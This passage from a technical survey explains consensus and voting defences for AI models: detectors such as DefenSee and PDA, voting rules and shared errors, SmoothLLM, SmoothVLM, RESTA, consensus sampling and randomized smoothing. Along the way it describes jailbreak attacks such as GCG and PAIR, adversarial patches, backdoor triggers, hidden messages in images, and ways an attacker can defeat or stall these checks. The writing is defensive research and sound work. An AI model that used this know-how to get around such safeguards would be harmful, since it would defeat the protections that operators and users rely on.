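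A judge can also detect a difference and resolve it wrongly. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy image of two parked motorcycles. Most of the variants' captions mentioned three motorcycles, while others mentioned two. The merging model detected the discrepancy but chose three because it was more frequent, and attributed the captions with two to possible cropping. An adjudicator that abstained whenever the captions disagreed about a number would have flagged this image.

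Judges that assess content instead of agreement make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that asks GPT-3.5 whether a prompt is an attack, and it let only 62.40% of ordinary prompts pass. It blocked a request for a list of red wines to go with steak, apparently because the request said to use letters "as bullets".

None of these criteria works for questions with many good answers. Zhang and colleagues found that JailGuard tended to flag prompts such as a request for names for a friendly Telegram group. The replies differ in content, so an entailment model or a careful judge should also find disagreement. An operator would have to exempt such requests or accept that the check will stop many of them.

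### Letting the model judge its own input

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) has the target model judge an input using several views of an image, without comparing replies or computing a numerical disagreement score. A heat map identifies the regions that most and least activate a vision network, another network cuts out the foreground, and a third reads any text in the image. GPT-4o describes the image views in words. The target model then receives these descriptions, the extracted text and the user's request, along with instructions to reason step by step about whether the input is harmful, and either answers or refuses.

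Before running this check, DefenSee compares the input's embedding with small sets of known malicious and benign requests. It computes one score from the closest malicious example and another from the distance to the closest benign one, with thresholds of 0.72 and 0.16. In the main text, the defence runs if either score exceeds its threshold, but in the appendix both must reach theirs. With scores of 0.50 and 0.30, for example, it would run under the main text's rule but not under the appendix's.

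On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that use generated pictures and printed words, DefenSee reduced the average success rate of attacks from about 47% to 1.40% on MiniGPT-4 and from about 41% to 0.08% on a LLaVA model. Much of this effect may come from the warning in the prompt, since AdaShield-A, which only adds such a warning, reached 8.11% and 0.18%. DefenSee wrongly refused 12.16% of ordinary requests on MiniGPT-4 and 13.76% on LLaVA, and raised the average time per query from 5.15 to 6.68 seconds. Wang, Fok and Thing tuned the two thresholds on samples from the benchmarks they used for evaluation. They did not test small pixel perturbations, which VALD addresses.

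### Asking questions with short answers

Another way to avoid comparing free text is to ask for answers that are easy to compare. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model without access to the image rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three questions, each about a single visual fact. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions. The language model then combines the three answers for each version into one, and a majority vote over the five combined answers picks the final one. These answers are short or come from a fixed list, so the vote can count matches. Counting matches is impossible for captions, so a language model combines the answers into a sentence instead.

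One of their examples shows a black and white cat in a green bowl. Under attack, the model described a black cat in a blue plastic bowl. When asked separately, it identified the cat as black and white and the bowl as green. The merged caption described the cat correctly but left out the colour of the bowl.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B and perturbations of at most 2 brightness steps per pixel, the method raised accuracy on attacked images from 44.5% to 75.4% for questions about pictures (VQA-v2) and from 24.8% to 57.0% for naming objects (ImageNet-D). It helped much less with captions. The caption score, which measures how well a caption matches human descriptions, rose from 0.753 to 0.774, compared with 0.858 for clean images without a defence. Splitting the question also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images from 62.5% to 75.8%, so part of the gain on that dataset is unrelated to attacks.

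Changing the question seems to matter more than running the model repeatedly. When Xu, Luo and Liu sampled several answers to the same question and took a vote, accuracy on attacked images was 32% on ImageNet-D and 49% on VQA-v2. Randomly augmenting the image alone gave 55% and 70%, and varying the question as well worked best, with 67% and 80%.

If the language model that handles the questions and answers is weak, it can reduce accuracy more than the attack does. In a lighter version of the method, this model reads five answers with their reasons and decides in one step. With GPT-4.1 mini in this role, the vision-language model Ovis2 reached 89.8% accuracy on attacked VQA-v2 images, compared with 88.0% without a defence. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to 61.2%.

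In a test on ImageNet-D, the full method took 15.5 seconds per image, a version that only rewrites the question and votes took 5.5 seconds, and the model without a defence took 4.5 seconds. No version abstains, even when the vote is three to two, but an operator could use the size of the majority as a disagreement score and flag narrow wins.

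## Combining the runs, and what shared errors do to a vote

Besides a disagreement score, the adjudicator needs a rule for turning several answers into one answer or none. The usual rules for $n$ runs are these.

- Unanimity releases an answer only if all $n$ runs give it.
- A quorum of $m$ out of $n$ releases an answer if at least $m$ runs give it. A majority vote is the quorum with the smallest $m$ above $n/2$.
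- Plurality releases the answer with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half.
- Averaging takes the mean probability of each class over the runs and releases the top class.
- The median rule does the same with the middle probability instead of the mean.
- Largest disagreement releases an answer only if even the two outputs furthest apart lie within a threshold.

Two runs can reveal an error, but outvoting it takes a third.

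Suppose each run is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs, always with the same wrong label, and independently of the other runs. The probability that exactly $j$ of $n$ runs are wrong is

$$\binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} .$$

If three runs are each independently wrong 10% of the time, all three are right in 72.9% of cases, one is wrong in 24.3%, two in 2.7% and all three in 0.1%. Requiring unanimity therefore gives a coverage of 73.0%, including the 0.1% of cases where the answer is wrong. A majority vote always gives an answer and is wrong in 2.8% of cases. Plurality gives the same result here because there is only one wrong label.

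Averaging also answers every time, but its error rate depends on which runs are confident. Suppose a correct run gives the right class a probability of 0.95 and a wrong run still gives it 0.40. With two of the three runs wrong, the average is still 0.58, so the rule errs only when all three are wrong, in 0.1% of cases. Now suppose a correct run gives the right class 0.70 and a wrong run gives it 0.01. One wrong run pulls the average down to 0.47, so the rule errs in 27.1% of cases, more often than a single run does. An attacker who can produce very confident errors therefore does better against averaging than against a vote. The median is unaffected by how extreme an outlier is. With two classes and three runs, it always matches the majority vote, with 2.8% wrong answers and full coverage.

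The result of the largest-disagreement rule depends on its threshold. If the threshold separates runs that differ in label from runs that agree, the rule gives the same result as unanimity. A lower threshold also flags runs that share a label but differ in confidence, which reduces coverage below 73.0%. At the highest possible threshold, the rule flags nothing. If the system then releases the answer to the original input, that answer is wrong 10% of the time.

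Assuming that wrong runs always give the same label is pessimistic for accidental errors. If there are nine wrong labels and each wrong run picks one at random, two wrong runs match one time in nine. A majority vote of three then releases a wrong answer in 0.33% of cases and finds no majority in 2.5%. The assumption fits targeted attacks better, because the attacker is trying to make the runs agree on one particular wrong label.

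When a vote includes the original input, a successful attack starts with one wrong vote because it has already fooled the model on that input. Suppose the attack survives one transformation 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, independently. Unanimity over the original and the two variants releases the wrong answer only if the attack survives both transformations, which happens in 3% of cases. A majority vote releases it if the attack survives either one, which happens in 37% of cases. But the majority vote gives the right answer in the remaining 63%, where unanimity abstains.

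### When the runs make the same mistakes

All of these figures rely on independence. Suppose instead that half of each run's errors are common to all runs. On 5% of inputs every run is wrong, and on the other 95% each run errs independently at a rate $r$. To keep each run's total at 10%, $r$ has to be about 5.3%. Unanimity among three runs then releases a wrong answer with probability

$$0.05 + 0.95\, r^3 \approx 0.0501 ,$$

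which is 50 times the figure for independent runs.

| Rule | Wrong answers released, independent errors | Coverage | Wrong answers released, half of errors shared | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 5.3% | 90.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 73.0% | 5.0% | 85.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% | 5.0% | 97.6% |
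| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 100% | 5.1% | 100% |

With independent errors, requiring four of five runs to agree gives fewer wrong answers and higher coverage than requiring all of three to agree, but it takes two more runs. With shared errors, adding runs hardly helps, and no rule based only on the labels can get the error rate below 5% without also withholding correct answers that look the same as the wrong ones. Coverage also rises when errors are shared, because the runs agree more often. An operator who watched only the flag rate might therefore mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in the system.

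In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs to one specification for deciding from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about a tenth as many joint failures.

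Different people wrote these programs, while the runs in a consensus over transformed inputs share the same weights and training history. The runs will therefore probably fail together at least as often as the programs did, except where a transformation happens to remove the cause of the error.

Runs tend to share errors when some inputs are harder than others, even if nothing else links the runs. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a run errs on a particular input, and suppose that the runs are independent once the input is fixed, as they are with fresh draws of noise. The chance that three runs are all wrong is then the average of $\theta^3$ over all inputs, which is never less than the cube of the average $\theta$. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with $\theta = 0.02$, and 10% are hard, with $\theta = 0.82$. A single run is wrong 10% of the time, and all three are wrong 5.5% of the time, compared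 with 0.1% if every input were equally hard. A majority vote is wrong 9.3% of the time, only slightly less often than a single run, because it removes nearly all the errors on easy inputs but adds errors on hard ones, where most runs are usually wrong.

An operator can check for shared errors with labelled inputs. If three variants are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong together on about one image. If they are all wrong on 50, the operator should expect a unanimity rule to release wrong answers on about 5% of similar images, and adding a fourth variant of the same kind is unlikely to change that.

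Some direct evidence for data diversity comes from software. In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991) injected faults into several pieces of commercial software and ran the faulty programs on related inputs whose outputs should have been identical or related in a simple way. They counted any unexpected difference as a detected error, and concluded that data diversity can detect errors effectively. This supports comparing runs more than it supports voting, because detection needs only one run to differ, while a vote needs most runs to be right. Injected faults may also be easier to expose than faults that survive a company's own testing.

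### Variants that no single input can corrupt

The N-variant systems of 2008 don't rely on copies failing independently. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues point out that ordinary data diversity offers only probabilistic assurance, because nobody knows in advance where a program's failure regions lie. Their own designs make it impossible for a stated class of attack to corrupt all the copies at once. Besides the Apache server with its two encodings of user numbers, they describe a program that runs as two copies in separate regions of memory. One copy uses only addresses that begin with a 0 bit, and the other uses only addresses that begin with a 1. Both copies receive the same input, so a complete address injected by an attacker can be valid in only one of them. The other copy hits an invalid address, and the monitor raises an alarm. The scheme doesn't depend on a secret, so the operator can publish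 all of it.

The assurance requires the copies to stay in equivalent states on normal inputs, which prevents false alarms, and to diverge in a way the monitor can detect on attacks in the stated class. Both properties hold because the engineers re-express trusted values, such as the stored user numbers, before the attacker sends anything. The attacker's value arrives without that re-expression, so the two copies decode it differently.

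Image transformations lack this asymmetry. The attacker's perturbation is already in the image when the operator blurs or compresses it, so the transformation acts on both the content and the perturbation. Images also have no equivalent of an invalid address, since a classifier returns a label for any array of pixels. How hard it is to fool every variant at once therefore depends on the model and the attack, and testing can only estimate it.

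Even the software guarantee covers only the stated class of attacks. An attacker can defeat the memory scheme by overwriting the three low-order bytes of an address and leaving the high-order byte alone, because each copy's address then keeps its own first bit.

### Votes when an attacker coordinates the errors

In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared voting rules under an attack designed to create shared errors. They combined six different object detectors, not six runs of one model. Each detector had trained on simulated aerial images in one kind of weather, such as fog or snow, and the 15 test sets mixed the conditions. The attack changed the detectors' outputs, not the images. For a given fraction of objects, it made three of the six detectors report the same wrong class.

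The plurality vote counted only the detectors that found the object. The quorum vote also required at least four of the six detectors to find it, whatever class they reported. The strict vote counted a missing detection as a vote. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of reported labels that are correct) and recall (the share of objects that the system finds and labels correctly).

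| Rule | No attack | Half of objects attacked | 90% of objects attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Plurality, most confident detector breaks ties | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Plurality, ties withheld | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Quorum | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Strict | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Consistency method | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The quorum did badly partly because it counted detections rather than matching labels. Three forged labels and one correct label satisfy it, and the forged class then wins three to one. A rule requiring four detectors to output the same class would have withheld the answer here. The two plurality votes gave different results because of ties. When three labels are forged and three are correct, neither class wins, and using the most confident detector's label recovers some of the correct answers.

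Leiva and colleagues propose the consistency method as an alternative. It learns from each detector's training data which of that detector's detections are likely to be wrong, then accepts as many of the rest as it can while keeping contradictions below a limit. It performed no better than plurality without an attack, but its performance fell less as the attack grew.

F1 penalises a system for withholding an answer, so it is a poor measure for a system that passes withheld cases to a reviewer. In a second test, with one colour and one infrared detector and no attack, the quorum raised precision from 78.5% to 96.2% and lowered recall from 58.8% to 48.4%. An operator with reviewers available might well prefer that trade-off. Plurality's gain on clean inputs is also weak evidence about a single model, because the six detectors had specialised in different weather and could detect what others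 missed.

### Votes on generated text

A vote on free-text replies needs some way to group them. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reduces each reply to a yes or no. It defends chatbots against jailbreaks by making $N$ copies of a prompt, changing a random share of the characters in each and collecting the model's replies. A judge $\mathrm{JB}$ returns 1 if a reply is a jailbreak and 0 if not. With $Q_j$ for the altered prompts and $\gamma$ for the vote margin, the outcome is

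$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the system returns one of the replies for which the judge's verdict equals $V$.

Replies with different wording can therefore agree. But the rule never abstains, so if the judge labels most of the replies as jailbroken, the rule returns one of them. An operator could refuse to answer in that case. The returned text also responds to a damaged prompt, so it is less useful on ordinary requests. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises character changes for this reason and looks for transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning.

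For a fixed prompt, the random copies are independent, so the binomial formula applies. With ten copies and $\gamma = 1/2$, jailbreaks win the vote 4.7% of the time if each copy has a 30% chance of producing one, and 85% of the time if that chance is 70%. Adding copies makes the outcome more predictable, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak that usually survives the alterations.

A guarantee for the vote therefore needs an assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) sets out one for jailbreaks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. The string is $k$-unstable if changing $k$ or more of its characters always makes the jailbreak fail. This is a strong condition, since it is violated if even one string with $k$ or more changes still works.

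*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) weakens the condition and applies the scheme to images. Its system, SmoothVLM, defends against adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image that the attacker can fill with any pixels. SmoothVLM sets a random share of the pixels to zero in each of $N$ copies, takes a majority vote on whether the replies carry out the attack, and returns a random reply from the winning group. Sun and colleagues assume that masking enough of the patch stops the attack with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. Because the system doesn't know where the patch is, it has to mask pixels across the whole image, and they subtract a further $\mu$ from that probability for the damage to the rest of the picture. If $\epsilon$ and $\mu$ are both 0.05 and the patch meets the assumption, the attack fails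 on each copy at least 90% of the time and, by the same arithmetic as before, on a majority of three copies at least 97.2% of the time.

In tests, SmoothVLM reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5.0% on two vision-language models, and the systems recovered the content of the benign image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. The vote depends on a judge that decides whether a reply means the same as the attacker's target text, which an experimenter knows but an operator usually doesn't. The version that Kadvil and colleagues ran for comparison with VALD doesn't need the target text because it compares each variant's caption with the original's.

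Sun and colleagues say an attack wins when it gets more than half of the votes, but their pseudocode also counts a tie as a win. If ten copies each have a 30% chance of giving an attacked reply, the attack wins 4.7% of the time under the definition and 15.0% under the pseudocode. Using an odd number of copies avoids ties.

A system can also vote on each token as the model writes it. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, RESTA, in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. It adds noise to the embeddings of the user's prompt instead of changing the prompt's characters.

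1. Make ten noisy copies of the embedded prompt, leaving the operator's own instructions untouched.
2. Let the model pick a next token for each copy.
3. Add the most common choice to the reply, and continue every copy from there.
4. After 20 tokens, stop voting and let the model finish the reply from the original prompt.

The vote covers only the opening because a model that starts by refusing or agreeing usually continues that way. This saves computation and needs no judge. Hase and colleagues tested it on Vicuna-13B with jailbreaks prepared in earlier work against the undefended model. GCG appends an optimised string of characters, while PAIR uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts. The last two columns measure usefulness on ordinary requests, as a win rate against reference replies and as the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed.

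| Defence | GCG attacks that succeed | PAIR attacks that succeed | Win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, noise of 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA did better on every measure, though the model still lost a good part of its ability to follow instructions. With noise of 0.4, it kept most of that ability (44.4%), but half of the PAIR attacks succeeded. The noise seems to matter more than the token vote. When Hase and colleagues kept the vote and went back to changing characters, 44% of GCG attacks succeeded.

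Voting on tokens can also split a majority. Suppose four copies choose "Sure", three choose "Sorry", two choose "I" and one chooses "Unfortunately". If the last six copies were about to refuse, most copies favour a refusal, but "Sure" wins the vote and every copy continues from it. Using a judge to group whole replies would avoid this. RESTA has no option to abstain, but an operator could flag a prompt when the winning tokens lead by only a few votes.

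### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare the probabilities that models give to a whole output instead of comparing finished outputs. They want to guard against harms that inspection can't detect, such as a message hidden in an image. They reason that an output is more likely to be safe if several models could have produced it with similar probability.

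The method takes $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, without needing to know which. Each model gives a distribution $p_i$ over outputs. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it and asks every model for the probability of $y$. Sort these probabilities from smallest to largest as $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(k)}(y)$. The method releases $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)} .$$

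If it has released nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains.

With three models and $s = 2$, if all three give an output a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 1 and the method always releases it. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.9 and the other two each give it 0.001, the ratio is about 0.003, so the method almost never releases it.

For any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, the probability $q(U)$ of releasing one of them satisfies

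$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U) ,$$

where $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$th smallest of the models' own probabilities of producing an unsafe output. In words, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The proof is short. The chance of drawing $y$ in a round is the average of all $k$ probabilities, which cancels the denominator of the ratio. The chance of releasing $y$ in that round is therefore the average of its $s$ smallest probabilities. That can't exceed its average probability under the $s$ safest models, and $R$ rounds multiply the chance by at most $R$. Nobody has to define $U$ for this to hold.

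The method abstains less often when the models overlap more. It abstains with probability $(1 - Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the chance of releasing an answer in one round and $R$ is the number of rounds. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, so the abstention rate is at most $0.9^R$. That limit is 35% for ten rounds and 1.5% for 40, but at 40 rounds the bound on risk has grown to 40 times the safe models' average risk.

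A small experiment used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources drew ordinary images from the same image model, and the third hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released no unsafe images, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 0% with four. With only 30 prompts, though, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources also had the same distribution, which is the best possible case for overlap. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because small differences in probability multiply from token to token. Short answers from a limited set suit consensus sampling much better.

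Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, criticise consensus sampling for abstaining often and for being very vulnerable to an attacker who manipulates the unsafe models. Their alternative never abstains and uses feedback to improve safety over time. The first criticism follows from the design. The second is limited by the risk bound, which already allows the remaining models to behave adversarially, so manipulation can push the risk up to the bound but not past it, provided that $s$ models really are safe. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, without further information about the models, a method that always answers can guarantee no better than $1/Z$ times the risk of the safest $s$, which is a factor of 100 if $Z$ is 0.01.

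An operator with one model could run consensus sampling on $k$ variants of an input, treating the model's output distribution on each variant as a separate source. The proof still holds, but its guarantee is relative to the $s$ safest variants, which may not be safe. If an attack makes the model produce an unsafe output with probability 0.6 on every variant, the bound with $R = 2$ is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1, and the method releases the first draw every time, even if that draw is unsafe.

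A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show when it meets a particular trigger. Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ separate models to defeat the method. When one model runs on several variants of an input, a single backdoor is present in every run, and only a transformation that destroys the trigger can help. If blur and compression both destroy the trigger and only the run on the original input is affected, then with $s = 2$ the bound is $R$ times the small risk of the two clean runs.

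## Votes over noise draws and masks that come with a proof

For blurred, compressed or posterised copies, only testing can show how often an attack survives every variant. Variants made with Gaussian noise or masks allow a proof. With Gaussian noise, one can calculate how much an attacker must alter an image before the outcome of a vote can change. Masks that black out parts of the image can be chosen so that at least one variant contains none of the attacker's pixels. Both proofs cover only attacks of bounded size, and both need many more runs than most of the systems described so far, which use only a handful of variants.

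### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result for noise, improving on weaker guarantees that other groups had found for the same vote. Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and defines a second classifier $g$ by an idealised vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

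In words, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ picks most often when random noise is added to $x$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that $g(x + \delta) = g(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $L_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the vote splits 90% to 10%, the radius $R$ is 0.64.

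These lengths refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change a single value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An attacker who spreads it evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture can change each by only about 0.66 steps. Attacks that change every pixel by 2 or 4 steps therefore lie well outside a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet. On a small CIFAR-10 image, the same length allows about 4.6 steps per value.

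### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ shifts the whole cloud by $\delta$. Suppose all we know about $f$ is that it assigns class A to 90% of the original cloud. For the proof, we find the classifier that fits this description and loses the most votes for A when the cloud shifts.

Images that lie ahead of $x$ in the direction of $\delta$ become more likely after the shift, and images that lie behind it become less likely. The worst classifier therefore places all its A votes as far back as possible. This makes region A a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For the half-space to contain 90% of the original cloud, its boundary has to lie $1.28\,\sigma$ ahead of $x$, or $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ in general. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer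 to this boundary, and the share of votes for A falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, an attack of length 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes, and an attack of length 0.64 can reduce that share to half. With two classes, A therefore keeps its majority as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more classes, the same argument also bounds the runner-up's share, which is largest when the runner-up's region is a half-space at the front of the cloud. A's smallest possible share equals the runner-up's largest possible share at the radius $R$ in the theorem.

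The argument doesn't depend on the internals of $f$, so it works for networks of any size. It also holds even though the noise doesn't remove the perturbation. On an ImageNet picture, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1, so an attack of that size moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly compared with the cloud's spread.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest anyone can guarantee without knowing more about $f$. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its majority vote. Real networks are not half-spaces, so a particular image may well withstand larger perturbations than its certificate covers.

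### PREDICT

For a neural network, $p_A$ is too complicated to calculate exactly, so an operator has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, one of which, PREDICT, returns only an answer.

1. Draw $n$ noisy copies of the input and run $f$ on each.
2. Count the votes for the two leading classes, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction.
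4. If that probability is at most $\alpha$, return the leading class. Otherwise, abstain.

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100 draws split between two classes, PREDICT abstains if the split is 66 to 34, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven with probability 0.0018. It answers if the split is 67 to 33, where the probability is 0.0009. Even a unanimous vote needs at least 11 draws to pass this test.

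The test guards against mistaking a chance lead for a real one. If the leading class has a true share of 52%, it would win an outright majority in only about 62% of repeated votes with 100 draws each. PREDICT is meant to return majority-stable decisions, which are answers that win the vote and win again when the random draws are repeated. It returns a class other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

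On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Extra draws reduce false flags without loosening the test, which the thresholds of earlier sections can't do. But PREDICT is not an attack detector. If an attack changes the true majority class, more draws only make PREDICT more likely to return the wrong class. An attacker can also force it to abstain by aiming for a near tie.

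### CERTIFY

CERTIFY returns an answer together with a radius.

1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw a second, much larger sample and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the candidate's true probability that holds with confidence $1 - \alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p_A} > 1/2$, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise, abstain.

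CERTIFY needs the second sample because the class that leads in a sample tends to have a higher share of the votes there than its true share. CERTIFY also cautiously treats all remaining votes as if they belonged to one rival. If a class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the theorem gives a radius of about 0.29 with $\sigma = 0.5$, but CERTIFY abstains because the leader has less than half. PREDICT would answer, since it compares only the top two classes.

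If all $n$ draws in the second sample agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The next table gives the resulting radius for $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Unanimous draws | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | below 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 100,000 takes a thousand times as much computation and makes the radius about 2.5 times as large. One dissenting vote among 100 lowers the radius from 0.75 to 0.67. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. PREDICT with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds.

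### What the certificate covers

The image a deployed system receives may already contain an attack. Suppose CERTIFY returns "dog" with a radius of 0.75 for that image. The vote is then "dog" for every image within 0.75 of the received one, which includes the original if the attacker moved it by less than 0.75. An attack of that size therefore didn't change the answer.

The answer may still be wrong. If $f$ classifies a dog as a fox under almost every draw of noise, CERTIFY returns "fox" with a large radius. The draws all use the same model and photograph, so they share errors too. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly, and CERTIFY can also return a radius for images in the other 33%.

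To measure correctness as well, researchers report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of labelled test images that CERTIFY classifies correctly and certifies to at least $r$. Certified accuracy is an estimate for similar images, whereas a radius applies to one particular input. Each certificate has a probability of up to $\alpha$ of being invalid, so when $\alpha = 0.001$, up to about 1,000 certificates may be invalid among a million inputs. An $L_2$ radius also offers little protection against an attacker who completely repaints a small area.

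### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed vote share, the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but stronger noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on noisy images for each $\sigma$ and reported which did best at each radius on ImageNet.

| Radius | Best $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
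|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Each noise level also limits the radius that can be certified. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius for any image is 0.95, even when all 100,000 draws agree. Cohen and colleagues list 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under $\sigma = 0.5$, but the limit at that noise level is 1.91 with their usual 100,000 draws, so the figure probably belongs to $\sigma = 1.0$.

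The theorem doesn't cover a system that tries to avoid the trade-off by running several noise levels and keeping the answer with the largest radius. Each level defines its own smoothed classifier, and the attacker can influence which one wins. Suppose weak noise gives "dog" with a radius of 0.8 and strong noise gives "fox" with a radius of 0.3, so the system answers "dog". A perturbation of length $d$ can lower one radius by up to $d$ and raise the other by up to $d$. An attack of length 0.35 could bring "dog" down to 0.45 and "fox" up to 0.65, and the system would switch to "fox". The answer is safe only up to half the difference between the radii, which is 0.25, although the system would report 0.8.

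Requiring all noise levels to agree has a simpler guarantee. If one level certifies "dog" within radius 0.8, it still votes "dog" after any smaller attack, so the system can't release another label. At worst, the levels disagree and the system abstains. If the attack is smaller than every level's certified radius, no vote changes, so the answer stays the same. The operator must divide the error allowance among the tests, for example by using $\alpha/3$ for each of three levels.

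Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, train a second network to choose $\sigma$ for each image. An attacker could target this selector as well, so they protect it with a vote of its own. The selector runs on many noisy copies of the image, and the system uses the median of its outputs. For a perturbation shorter than $D$ and selector noise $\sigma_m$, the median after the attack must lie between the percentiles

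$$\Phi(-D/\sigma_m) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(D/\sigma_m)$$

of the outputs before it. If $D$ is half of $\sigma_m$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Hase and colleagues then certify the image at every noise level the selector might choose in that range. They keep the smallest radius, cap it at $D$, and set it to zero if any level gives a wrong label or abstains. A selector whose outputs vary widely therefore makes the certificate weaker.

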